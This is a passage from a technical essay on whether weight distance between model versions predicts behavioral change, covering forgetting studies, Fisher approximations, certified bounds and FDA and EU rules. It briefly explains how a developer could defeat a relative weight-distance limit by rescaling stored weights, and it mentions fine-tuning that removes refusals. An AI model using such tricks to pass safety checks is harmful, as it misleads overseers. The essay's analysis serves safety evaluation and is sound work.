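As the table above shows, the diagonal version halves the estimated divergence when $u$ and $v$ both grow, because it leaves out their combined effect. It also overestimates the divergence when the two changes cancel. For a rescaling from $(1, 1)$ to $(1.1, 0.909)$, the true divergence is 0, the full matrix gives 0.00004 nats, and the diagonal gives 0.009, which is close to its estimate for raising both weights by 0.1.

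Some methods also replace the outputs $y$ drawn from the network with the targets in the training data. Researchers call the result the empirical Fisher matrix, and both Martens and Grosse warn against confusing it with the real one. For example, if the one-neuron network fits its target exactly, its loss gradient is zero, and so is the empirical Fisher matrix. A penalty based on this matrix would not restrict the weights at all, even though the network has just learned the task that the penalty should protect.

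Benjamin and colleagues avoid the matrix by storing 1,024 examples from earlier tasks, along with the network's outputs on them, and penalizing any change in those outputs. They tested this on eight versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently in each version. The penalty preserved accuracy on the first version better than EWC or retraining on the same stored examples, but no better than synaptic intelligence, which weights each parameter by its contribution to reducing the loss. The stored examples took up less memory than the extra numbers that EWC keeps.

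In *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023) try to avoid both stored examples and the straight-line approximation. They argue that much of EWC's weakness comes from the quadratic formula itself, because it ignores how changes in different layers multiply each other. Their approximation, LAFTR, records which ReLU neurons the old network switches on for each input. It then runs the new weights with the same neurons held on or off, and compares the outputs with the old network's.

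In the one-neuron example, the neuron is on at $x = 1$, so LAFTR computes the new output as the new $u$ times the new $v$. This gives the true divergence in every row of the table, including 0 for the rescaling. LAFTR fails when neurons switch on or off. For example, it wrongly gives a difference of 0 between $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. The path metric without its sign condition fails on the same pair.

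A second version, called BGLN, doesn't need the old inputs. It stores how often each neuron was on and the mean and covariance of the data, then draws artificial inputs and random on-off states that match these statistics. The table shows average accuracy over all tasks after training on the last one. In the split datasets, each task covers a few of the classes. OSLA approximates the Fisher matrix in more detail than EWC does, and S-FSVI stores real examples.

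| Method | Split MNIST | Shuffled-pixel MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 63.1 | 84.0 | 71.6 |
| OSLA | 80.6 | 95.7 | 72.6 |
| BGLN, KL | – | – | 72.4 |
| BGLN, squared difference | 99.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| S-FSVI | 99.5 | 95.8 | 77.6 |

BGLN clearly beats EWC on the two digit datasets, but on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, its advantage is small and depends on the output distance. Storing separate statistics for each class raised BGLN's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 77.8. To isolate the effect of the quadratic formula, Dhawan and colleagues also compared LAFTR with a linearized network, which makes the same approximation as the full matrix. When both used stored examples, LAFTR scored 78.3 and the linearized network 77.6. LAFTR's estimates also correlated better with the true output distance, and this advantage grew with the network's depth. The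 quadratic formula therefore estimates output distance less well, but in this comparison it lowered accuracy by less than a point.

Accuracy on old tasks tests a distance only indirectly, and the models tested here are small image classifiers. A developer checking the safety of an updated model has the new weights and usually some relevant inputs. Running the old and new models on those inputs measures the actual change on them, so an approximation adds nothing.

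### Which inputs, and how many

Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred examples were usually enough to estimate the average output distance to within a few percent, though some comparisons needed closer to 1,000. Although the space of possible functions is infinite-dimensional, the average distance is a single number whose sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so estimating it takes little compute.

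The average can still hide a large change on a few inputs. Suppose an update changes the output by 10 on one input in 10,000 and by 0.01 on all the others. The true average squared difference is about 0.0101, nearly all of it from the rare input. A sample of 500 inputs misses that input about 95 percent of the time, and the estimate is 0.0001, about a hundredth of the true value. The spread within the sample does not reveal the error, because all 500 differences are equally small.

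We can at least limit how common such inputs are. Suppose the outputs are unchanged on all $n$ sampled inputs. If a fraction $p$ of inputs had changed, the chance of seeing none of them would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

which is the 95 percent upper limit on the changed fraction. With 1,000 unchanged samples, up to 0.3 percent of inputs may still have changed. A service that handles a million requests a day could therefore see 3,000 changed responses daily. To bring the limit down to one in a million, we would need 3 million samples without a single change.

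This calculation assumes independent samples from the distribution that the model will face. If the test distribution differs from that one, but no input is more than $c$ times as common in use as in the test, then the fraction of inputs on which the model's behavior changed is at most $c$ times as large in use as in the test. This bound fails if the test distribution leaves out inputs that occur in use. The samples must also be separate from any used to preserve the network's behavior during training, because a network trained to keep its outputs on 1,024 stored examples could still change elsewhere.

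Replacing the average with a maximum over all inputs would remove the dependence on $\mu$, but sampling can't measure that maximum, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens. Searching for inputs with large changes is still useful, since each one found proves that the maximum is at least that large, but failing to find any doesn't prove an upper limit. Proving one requires a mathematical bound such as the path metric, which again depends on the weights.

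### Equal distances with unequal consequences

KL divergence and total variation don't measure how much each outcome matters. Suppose a model opens its answers with "Sure" 90 percent of the time and "Certainly" 10 percent of the time, and an update changes this to 80 and 20 percent. Suppose another update makes the model help with a request for a weapon design 20 percent of the time instead of 10, and it refuses the rest of the time. Both changes have the same KL divergence and total variation. A developer who sets one limit for both must either reject harmless changes in wording or accept twice as many dangerous answers.

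Measuring the rate of a harmful behavior directly avoids this, but only for behaviors that someone has thought of and can recognize in a response. A limit on total variation also covers the others, regardless of how much harm they do.

The distance can also be out of proportion to the change in behavior when a system turns probabilities into decisions. A scan classifier that flags a tumor above 50 percent might move from 49 to 51 percent on one patient and from 80 to 90 percent on another. The first change measures 0.0008 nats and reverses the decision. The second measures 0.044 nats, more than fifty times as much, but leaves the decision unchanged. Pinsker's inequality limits how much the frequency of a behavior can change in a model that samples from its probabilities, but not how many decisions can change in a system that always takes the most probable option, as many language models do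 when users turn off random sampling.

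## How well weight distance has predicted behavioral change in experiments

Because of symmetries in a network's weights, weight distance can misrepresent behavioral change by any factor, but ordinary training doesn't involve rescalings such as multiplying weights by 100. Experiments are needed to show how inaccurate the measure is in practice. Only a few have measured weight change and behavioral change on the same networks, and most of those networks were small.

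### Distances along a training run

In 2018, Benjamin and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and saved its weights repeatedly during training. They compared the Euclidean distance between saved weights with the distance between the networks' output probabilities on the same images. They made this comparison between successive updates, between successive epochs, and between each saved network and the starting point.

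At all three scales, the same weight distance corresponded to a larger change in outputs early in training than late in training. The ratio of output change to weight change fell until around epoch 60, when the test error stopped improving, and then stayed roughly constant. The network's weights and outputs both kept changing between epochs after that.

How closely the distance between weights tracked the distance between outputs depended on the interval measured. The two distances rose together when measured from the start of training, though the relationship changed as training went on. Between successive updates, they were more strongly correlated late in training than early on, when the network was learning fastest. Between successive epochs, the correlation was negative for most of training, so the outputs tended to change less in epochs when the weights moved further.

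The scale symmetry of batch-normalized weights can't fully explain why the ratio between behavioral change and weight distance varies during training. Batch normalization could contribute, since a step of fixed length turns a long weight vector less than a short one. But when Benjamin and colleagues removed batch normalization, the ratio measured between successive updates varied more during training. When they also removed weight decay, the weights moved further at all three scales, especially late in training, and the ratio still changed considerably.

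The softmax may be part of the explanation. Raising one of two class scores by 0.1 raises that class's probability from 50 percent to 52.5 percent, but from 99 percent to only 99.09 percent. As a classifier becomes confident on most images, the same change in its scores has less effect on its probabilities.

Benjamin and colleagues also trained three networks from different random starting weights on 5,000 of the images. Although the networks began far apart in weight space and moved further apart, their outputs were nearly the same at the start and followed almost the same path early in training. The outputs diverged later.

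### Eleven predictors of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, asked which measure of change best predicts forgetting. They wanted to explain why language models kept more of their earlier abilities when fine-tuned with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model's own correct answers, than with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. Comparing many measures takes many training runs, so they used a small image network with two hidden layers.

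They first trained the network on two tasks at once, with 500 images for each. One task was to recognize items of clothing. The other was to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct labels for a 4. They then fine-tuned the network on the digit task alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. They tested five training methods, each with 15 learning rates and several other settings, and collected about 500 results per method, including checkpoints saved partway through training.

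The $R^2$ reported for each measure is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted quadratic function of that measure accounts for. A value of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, old model first (forward) | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, new model first (reverse) | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
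| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values (L1) | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations, Euclidean | 0.55 |
| Change in internal activations, L1 | 0.52 |

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The table has no row for plain Euclidean weight distance, which engineers use most. Two other candidates, the sparsity and the rank of the weight change, have no $R^2$ value.

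All the output measures used only digit images, although forgetting was measured on clothing images. The Fisher-weighted distance used clothing images to estimate how sensitive the network was to each weight, but it still fitted the forgetting much worse than KL divergence did. Shenfeld and colleagues saw forgetting after some small weight changes and none after some large ones.

However, the Euclidean distance between output probabilities predicted slightly worse than two of the weight measures, so comparing outputs didn't guarantee a good prediction. This may be because the distance barely changes when a small probability becomes tiny. If the old network splits its probability evenly between two acceptable digits and training moves the split to 99 and 1 percent, the forward KL divergence is 1.61 nats and the Euclidean distance is 0.69. At 99.99 and 0.01 percent, the divergence more than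 doubles to 3.91 nats, but the distance rises only to 0.71. Supervised training that labels every even digit as 0 similarly pushes the probabilities of the other even digits toward zero.

Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the KL divergence on purpose, which is stronger evidence than a fitted curve. For each digit image, they found the distribution over correct labels closest in KL divergence to the original network's output, and drew training labels from it. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

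### Sparse updates and rounding

Earlier work reported that RL changes only a small share of a model's weights, while supervised fine-tuning changes nearly all of them. This suggested another weight-based explanation for why RL forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparse weight changes in their runs to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps about two to three significant decimal digits.

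Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. If a training step changes a weight of that size by 0.00001, the result rounds back to the old value. The next small step is lost the same way, so the steps never accumulate. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training in 32-bit format, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse. The number of weights that changed had depended on the numerical format, not on a difference in what the models learned.

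### Language models

Shenfeld and colleagues give $R^2$ values for weight measures only for the small image network. For language models, they report a fit only for KL divergence, and it is weaker, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. The models were 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, then tested on unrelated benchmarks. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating KL and accuracy, and point out that the errors around the curve average zero. Errors average zero in any least-squares fit with a constant term, so this doesn't show that noise was the cause.

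Later tests on language models showed a looser connection. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle where the solver must write an equation that reaches a target number. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, including two safety datasets. For two small models, each trained on every task by two supervised methods and one RL method, the correlation between forward KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, which means a linear fit explains only 27 percent of the variation in forgetting.

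Much of the looseness in the correlation comes from pooling the three tasks. When calculated for each task from the paper's figures, the correlation is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two, with six data points per task. KL values were far larger for Countdown than for the other tasks. A Llama model trained on Countdown with RL had a divergence of 70.6 and showed no measurable forgetting. A Qwen model trained on general knowledge with a supervised method had a divergence of only 3.0 but lost 14 points. A KL limit chosen on one task would therefore be useless on another.

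The high correlations within tasks also come partly from the difference between training methods, because the RL runs had both low divergence and little forgetting. Among only the four supervised runs per task, the correlation is still 0.75 for instruction following and 0.91 for general knowledge, but it falls to −0.18 for Countdown. Chen and colleagues note that among supervised runs, a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting.

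In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) studied models trained on two collections of new documents, one of biomedical texts and one of synthetic news that contradicted the models' existing knowledge. They correlated the average KL divergence per token on the training data with the loss of ability in instruction following and mathematics.

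| Model | Documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation is calculated from six points, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. With so few points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and all of these are well below that. The table is weak evidence against KL divergence as a predictor, but it doesn't confirm the 0.96 correlation from the image network.

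In one case from the same experiments, restricting the weights with LoRA preserved more than penalizing the outputs for KL divergence from the original model did. The next table shows scores before and after training on the news documents with each method.

| | Qwen: instruction following | Qwen: news questions | Llama: instruction following | Llama: news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.7 | 15.5 | 85.3 | 20.1 |
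| Full fine-tuning | 65.8 | 40.9 | 68.1 | 35.1 |
| With KL penalty | 69.8 | 40.1 | 64.9 | 33.7 |
| With LoRA | 75.9 | 35.6 | 80.8 | 31.0 |

LoRA kept more of the old ability in both models, but it also learned less of the news. On the biomedical documents, its advantage disappeared for Qwen, which scored 74.5 on instruction following with LoRA and 75.2 with full fine-tuning. LoRA limits the directions in which the weights can move but not how far, so these results don't test weight distance. They show that a penalty on output change can fail to protect abilities that the training data don't exercise.

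Neither of these later papers compares KL divergence with weight distance, so the large gap between the two in the image network may be smaller in language models, or absent.

### A smaller move with better retention

One language-model experiment reports weight distances, and its result supports using them to predict behavioral change. Li and colleagues compared standard fine-tuning of SmolLM3-3B with their method, RAFT, which rewrites the training answers in the model's own style and penalizes changes in its output probabilities. The average relative weight distance was 4.58 percent with RAFT and 5.24 percent with standard fine-tuning. RAFT also preserved more ability on MS-Bench, a general question-answering benchmark, and on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

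| SmolLM3-3B, average over five subject areas | MS-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 68.0 | 31.2 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 61.5 | 24.9 |
| RAFT | 66.8 | 31.4 |

Li and colleagues take the smaller distance as evidence that RAFT overwrites less of what the model knew, though they add that distance isn't the only factor. Two methods tested on one model are too few to calculate a meaningful correlation. The differences in distance and forgetting also don't match well in size. RAFT's distance was about 13 percent smaller, but its drop on MS-Bench was about 80 percent smaller, and its drop on IFEval disappeared. If distance alone determined forgetting, forgetting would have to rise very steeply between distances of 4.58 and 5.24 percent. The two methods also used different training answers and loss functions, either of which could have reduced both the distance and the forgetting.

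Some researchers go further and use the distance as a proxy for the ability. *An efficient forgetting-aware fine-tuning framework for pretrained universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) studies models that predict how atoms interact. It measures forgetting by the loss on the original training data, but uses the shift in a model's parameters to assess how well the model preserves its generality. RAFT's single comparison is not enough evidence to support that use.

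### Symmetry or unequal sensitivity

Weight distance can fail to predict behavioral change because of symmetry or because outputs are more sensitive to some weights than to others. These experiments don't separate the two causes. Unequal sensitivity would still be a problem in a network with no symmetries.

The two-input network $f(x) = v\max(0, u \cdot x)$, with $u = (2, 1)$ and $v = 2$, shows why. Suppose the old task contains only the input $(1, 0)$. Adding 0.3 to $u_1$ raises the output there from 4 to 4.6, while adding 0.3 to $u_2$ leaves it at 4. Both changes have the same length and start from the same weights. The change to $u_2$ is harmless for the old task, but it isn't a symmetry of the network, because it raises the output at $(0, 1)$ from 2 to 2.6.

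Unequal sensitivity probably matters more than symmetries in the forgetting experiment with the small image network. Each fine-tuning run started from a pretrained network, so the runs didn't begin from differently scaled weights, and small gradient steps don't move along symmetries. Shenfeld and colleagues' analysis of individual training steps also supports this. They measured the angle between each step and the direction that would raise the clothing loss fastest, and found that steps that changed the output distribution more tended to point more in that direction. An angle doesn't depend on the length of the step, so direction mattered independently of length.

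The Fisher-weighted distance complicates this account. It allows for unequal sensitivity and doesn't change when the same rescaling is applied to both networks. The spectral norm has neither advantage, yet the Fisher-weighted distance had no higher an $R^2$. The most likely explanation is that many runs moved the weights outside the small region where the Fisher approximation works.

Symmetry should matter more for networks with separate starting points, like the three that Benjamin and colleagues trained, because their neurons are in unrelated orders. But the networks could also differ in ways that reordering the neurons wouldn't remove, and the experiment doesn't measure how much of the distance comes from neuron order and how much from these other differences.

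An experiment could test whether symmetry or unequal sensitivity is the main reason weight distance predicts forgetting poorly by adding measures that ignore symmetries, such as the path metric, to the comparison without rescaling the networks. Symmetry would be the main reason if these measures predicted forgetting much better than ordinary weight distance, and unequal sensitivity would be if they did no better. Randomly rescaling the trained networks and recomputing the table of predictors would not answer this question. It would only make the weight distances worse predictors, by an amount that depends on the chosen factors, much as random rescaling made magnitude pruning worse.

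### When the distance is still informative

Weight distance is most trustworthy when the updates being compared point in nearly the same direction. For a short move along a fixed direction $\Delta$, the outputs change in proportion to the distance:

$$f_{\theta_0 + t\Delta}(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + t\, \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x) \cdot \Delta$$

The fine-tuning step from $(2, 1, 2)$ to $(2.1, 1.2, 1.8)$ covers a distance of 0.3 and lowers the output at $(1, 0)$ by 0.22. Halfway through the step, at a distance of 0.15, the output has fallen by 0.105, close to half as much. Adding 0.3 to $u_1$ instead covers the same distance as the full step but changes the output by 0.6.

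Two updates are more likely to share a direction if they start from the same weights, in the same architecture, and use the same optimizer and similar data. Starting from the same weights rules out differences in scale and neuron order. Using the same optimizer, weight decay and number format matters because all three affect how far the weights move, as the experiments above found for weight decay and bfloat16. Similar data matter because the data largely determine which outputs an update changes.

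Weight distance can predict behavioral change poorly even when networks share a starting point and architecture, if other conditions differ. Shenfeld and colleagues' image runs shared both but used different training labels and objectives, and the weight measures accounted for at most 58 percent of the variation in forgetting. Even within a single run, Benjamin and colleagues found that the same weight distance corresponded to different amounts of behavioral change at different stages of training.

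A developer who fine-tunes the same model every month with the same recipe could reasonably use weight distance as a check that takes little compute. If updates usually move the weights by about 1 percent and one moves them by 4 percent, something in the data or settings has probably changed, and the developer should investigate before release. A distance near the usual 1 percent is much less informative, because a small batch of harmful examples could change the direction of the update without increasing its size.

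## What a limit on weight distance certifies about behavior

Weight distance is useful as a monthly alarm even if it is sometimes wrong. A developer might want to rely on it for more than that, and release an updated model without repeating the safety tests because its weights stayed close to those of the version that passed. That argument has four premises:

1. The tested model behaved acceptably.
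2. The updated weights lie within a distance $r$ of the tested ones.
3. No weights within that distance change the outputs by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$.
4. If the outputs change by no more than $\varepsilon$, the test results still hold.

### The evidence each premise needs

Evidence that the tested model behaved acceptably comes only from the tests, so it is only as good as their coverage. If the tests missed a fault, an update that barely changes the model will probably leave it in place.

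To show that the updated weights are within $r$, a developer needs both weight files, a stated formula for the distance and a fixed reference point. If the developer measures each update from the previous release, twelve monthly updates of 1 percent can take the weights about 12 percent away from the version that passed the tests. The budget in *STABLE* also restarts from wherever the previous task left the weights, so after 100 tasks they could be up to 100 times the budget away from where they began. Weight distance also leaves out everything other than the weights, so a new system prompt (the standing instructions a chat model receives) can change a model's behavior while the distance is zero.

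Whether a test result still holds depends on the margin by which the model passed. Suppose a test requires the model to refuse at least 95 percent of dangerous requests, and its true refusal rate is 97 percent. For that rate to fall to 95 percent, the KL divergence from the old model to the new one must be at least about 0.0049 nats. Keeping the average divergence on such requests below 0.0048 nats therefore preserves the pass. This limit applies to the model's whole responses, sampled at random. For a software agent that takes 50 actions in a row, it has to apply to all 50 actions together.

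The claim that nearby weights give similar outputs is harder to support, because it covers every setting within the radius, including all those that nobody has built or run:

$$\max_{\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert \le r} D(\theta_0, \theta) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the tested weights and $D$ is the chosen measure of output change. This premise is the only one that links weight distance to behavioral change. A developer can do without it by running the updated model and measuring how much its outputs changed, but then the weight limit adds nothing for that update. The limit saves work only if someone has already established how much the outputs can change for any weights within it.

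A record of harmless past updates doesn't show that every update within a distance limit is harmless, because it covers only the directions those updates took. Testing the model with random noise added to its weights doesn't show this either. In a model with 8 billion weights, a random step typically has only about 1/89,000 of its length along the direction that changes a given output fastest, so random tests would produce a tiny fraction of the worst-case change.

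### Two updates under a 1 percent limit

Suppose a reviewer accepts any update that moves the weights by at most 1 percent of their norm. The tested model is the network $f(x) = v\max(0, u \cdot x)$ with $u = (20, 10)$ and $v = 0.2$, which computes the same function as our usual weights $(2, 1, 2)$. The system answers "yes" when the output exceeds 5, so its answer is "yes" at $(1, 1)$, where the output is 6, and "no" at $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$.

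The rescaling update multiplies $u$ by 1.02 and divides $v$ by 1.02. The doubling update raises $v$ from 0.2 to 0.4 and leaves $u$ unchanged. For the rows on loss and KL divergence, we assume that the tested network fits its targets exactly at the four inputs, that the loss is half the mean squared error, and that the outputs have noise with standard deviation 1.

| Measure | Rescaling update | Doubling update |
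|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Relative distance | 2.0% (rejected) | 0.9% (accepted) |
| Mean per-weight relative change | 2.0% | 33% |
| Largest rise in loss, estimated from ordinary sharpness | 35 | 7 |
| Largest rise in loss, estimated from adaptive sharpness | 0.013 | 11 |
| Path metric | 0 | 6 |
| KL divergence, Fisher approximation | 0.000001 nats | 7 nats |
| KL divergence, measured | 0 | 7 nats |
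| Changed answers | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The reviewer rejects the rescaling, which changes no outputs, and accepts an update that doubles every nonzero output. The doubling raises the output at $(1, 0)$ from 4 to 8, which changes the answer from "no" to "yes". The sharpness rows combine the curvature at the tested weights with the size of each step. Ordinary sharpness makes the rescaling look five times as dangerous as the doubling, while adaptive sharpness correctly ranks the doubling as more dangerous.

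The result depends on how the developer stored the tested model. If the stored weights had been $(2, 1, 2)$, doubling $v$ would have moved them by 67 percent, and the reviewer would have rejected the update. A developer can also use this dependence to defeat the limit. Storing the tested model as $(2000, 1000, 0.002)$ raises its norm to about 2,236, so the 1 percent limit allows a move of about 22. An update could then raise $v$ from 0.002 to 22, which multiplies the outputs by 11,000.

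Kim's public checkpoints were close to balanced, so a scale difference as large as the one in this example may be rare in practice. But a reviewer can't tell whether a given model is an exception without checking its scales.

### What each measure needs and guarantees

The path metric and the measured KL divergence both gave the right result for the two updates, but they have different requirements. Sharpness describes a single network, so the distinction between joint and separate invariance doesn't apply to it. The certified box is the interval construction of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues.

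| Measure | Symmetries it respects | Works for attention? | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean weight distance | Jointly: reordering, rotations | Only rotations inside a head leave it unchanged | Both sets of weights | Nothing without a constant valid for the whole region |
| Mean per-weight relative change | Jointly: rescaling, reordering | Only scaling of coordinates leaves it unchanged | Both sets of weights, with no zeros in the old one | Nothing without such a constant |
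| Smallest distance over equivalent weights | Separately: every symmetry in the search | Yes, but the distance can collapse | Both sets of weights and a search | Nothing if the search includes rescaling |
| Certified box | None required: the box belongs to the stored weights | Only if the bounding method covers attention | Tested weights and a set of inputs | A limit on outputs for every setting in the box, on those inputs |
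| Adaptive sharpness | Rescaling, reordering | Only scaling of coordinates leaves it unchanged | One set of weights and labeled data | An estimate of the rise in loss nearby |
| Geodesic sharpness | Rescaling, reordering, invertible matrices in heads | Yes, with approximations | One set of weights and labeled data | An estimate of the rise in loss nearby |
| Path metric | Separately: rescaling. Jointly: reordering | No | Both sets of weights, with matching signs | A limit on output change for every input of a given size |
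| Full Fisher approximation | Jointly: rescaling, reordering, invertible matrices in heads | Yes | Both sets of weights and unlabeled inputs | An estimate for small moves |
| Output distance, such as KL divergence | Separately: all | Yes | Both networks and a set of inputs | The change on those inputs, and a statistical limit for the distribution they come from |

For a language model, only the certified box and the output distance can guarantee anything about an update, and both depend on a set of inputs. The path metric doesn't require a set of inputs, but its theorem excludes attention and its limit can be very loose. Gonon and colleagues suggest that future work could bound the average change over a given distribution of inputs. That limit might be tighter, but someone would again have to choose the inputs.

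### What a weight limit can still do

A weight distance of exactly zero guarantees identical outputs if the rest of the system also stays the same. Any other value means the weights changed. A checksum, a short code that software computes from a file, detects changes just as reliably, but the distance also helps a developer notice when a change is unusually large.

Limits on weight distance can also stabilize training by keeping each step in the region where the optimizer's approximation is accurate, as damping does. If the limit is too loose or too tight, training goes worse and the developer can adjust the limit. A developer who uses the limit to argue that a model is safe gets no such feedback, because a harmful change may stay hidden until someone runs into it.

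A limit can support a real guarantee if the developer fixes the stored weights and supplies a constant that is valid for the whole permitted region. This is possible for the small network above. Take any input whose coordinates lie between $-1$ and 1, and suppose an update moves $u$ by a distance $p$ and $v$ by a distance $q$. The change in output is then at most

$$(|v| + q)\,\sqrt2\, p + 3kq$$

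where $k$ is 1 if the tested weights are stored as $(2, 1, 2)$ and 10 if they are stored as $(20, 10, 0.2)$. The factor $\sqrt2$ is the greatest length of such an input, and $3k$ is the largest weighted sum that the old neuron can produce. Maximizing this expression over all moves of up to 1 percent gives 0.124 for the first version and 6.7 for the second. With the first version, the limit guarantees that an output of 6 stays above 5, so the "yes" at $(1, 1)$ is safe. With the second, it guarantees almost nothing.

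Certifying a box around the weights of a larger network works the same way but takes more calculation. The constant has to be valid for all weights that an update could reach, including those that make the network more sensitive than it was at the start. In Gonon and colleagues' bounds, for example, the constant contains $R^{L-1}$, where $R$ limits the sum of the absolute weights in each row of every matrix in both networks. Suppose each row of the tested network has 1,000 weights whose absolute values sum to 1. If every weight may move by 0.0001, a row's sum can reach 1.1. For a network with ten layers, $1.1^9$ makes the constant 2.4 times as large as the one calculated from the tested weights alone. With 100 layers, it would be more than 12,000 times as large.

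### Why sensitivity at one point is only an estimate

A tempting shortcut is to measure how sensitive the outputs are at the tested weights and multiply by $r$. The derivative of the output with respect to the weights gives this sensitivity, but a guarantee needs the largest derivative anywhere in the region:

$$|f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x)| \;\le\; r \max_{\lVert\theta' - \theta_0\rVert \le r} \lVert \nabla_{\theta'} f_{\theta'}(x) \rVert$$

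At the weights $(2, 1, 2)$ and the input $(1, 1)$, the derivative has length $\sqrt{17} \approx 4.12$. Multiplying this by the 1 percent radius of 0.03 gives an estimate of 0.1237. This is close to the true worst case of 0.1243 but slightly below it, so even at this small radius the estimate is not a safe upper bound.

The shortcut fails completely at other inputs. At $(-0.5, 0.98)$, the weighted sum is $-0.02$, so the neuron is off and the derivative is zero. The shortcut therefore predicts that no small update can affect the output. Yet moving $u$ by 0.03 toward this input raises the sum to 0.013, which switches the neuron on and produces an output of 0.026. This output is small, but in a deep network the later layers could amplify it.

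The Fisher matrix and the curvature of the loss have the same limitation. A search for the most harmful update within the radius checks other points, but it can miss the worst one, so the certified-box methods compute bounds instead.

### How official texts define a significant change

Regulators also have to decide when an updated model needs new scrutiny. A medical device manufacturer must generally make a new submission when a change affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). This test concerns the effects of a change and includes no measure of how far the weights moved.

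The guidance lets a manufacturer get planned changes approved in advance through a plan that describes the changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and validate them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The August 2025 edition recommends the same three parts. The validation methods must include acceptance criteria that the manufacturer chose beforehand. The 2024 edition also says that test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites. A retrained model that fails the criteria deviates from the plan, and a significant change outside the plan probably requires a new submission.

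The FDA also limits one kind of gradual drift. A manufacturer can seek clearance for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under an approved plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorized before those changes. This prevents a chain of small updates from shifting the reference point, which can happen when a developer measures weight distance from the latest release.

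Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model can take on the legal duties of a provider. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines use the computation spent on the modification as an indicator of such a change, with a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls this threshold high and says that most fine-tuning will fall below it. It also says that the guidelines aren't legally binding.

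If the modifier doesn't know the original amount and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation.

Training computation has some of the same weaknesses as weight distance for judging behavior. For a given model, it is roughly proportional to the amount of training data. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the threshold corresponds to about 5 trillion. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would use 1/500,000 of that, whether it taught the model a new writing style or to stop refusing dangerous requests. But the threshold was designed to allocate legal duties, and staying below it doesn't mean the modified model is safe. It also doesn't apply to a provider's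 own updates, which the Commission treats as part of the same model's lifecycle. Providers of models with systemic risk must keep assessing that risk throughout the lifecycle.

Neither the FDA nor the Commission uses weight distance in its definition of a significant change.

### A sounder limit

Drawing on the FDA's approach, a developer could set a better limit by deciding before an update which results would be acceptable, then measuring those results. For a chat model, the limit could start by naming the exact version that passed the full tests, including its system prompt, sampling settings and number format. The developer would compare every update with that version until the next full test. If the limit also includes a weight distance, the developer should state the norm and how the weights are stored, and merge any adapters before measuring the distance.

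The main part would be a limit on how much the outputs may change on specified sets of inputs. One set could be a fresh random sample of real requests that the developer hasn't used for training. Others could cover the tasks that users depend on most and the requests that the model should refuse. The limit on each set should come from the margin in the relevant test, as with the 0.0048 nats in the refusal example, and should allow for sampling error. The developer can estimate the divergence without human graders by sampling responses from the old model and calculating their probabilities under both models.

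Choosing the input sets is difficult. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that nobody can measure how a large model changes on all its earlier tasks, because there are too many, possibly infinitely many. They propose measuring the divergence on the new task instead. That measurement could prompt an earlier check, but it predicted forgetting less reliably in language models, and it can't replace measurements on the inputs where a mistake would do the most harm.

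Rare but severe behaviors need their own tests, because they barely change an average over ordinary requests. To test for help with weapons, for example, the developer should try many such requests in varied phrasings and have people or other models search for phrasings that get the model to help. The developer should judge the results by the rate of harmful answers, because a divergence doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Comparing outputs can't rule out failures on kinds of requests that nobody tried, so the limit should state which requests the tests covered.

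Finally, the limit should list the events that require a full retest:

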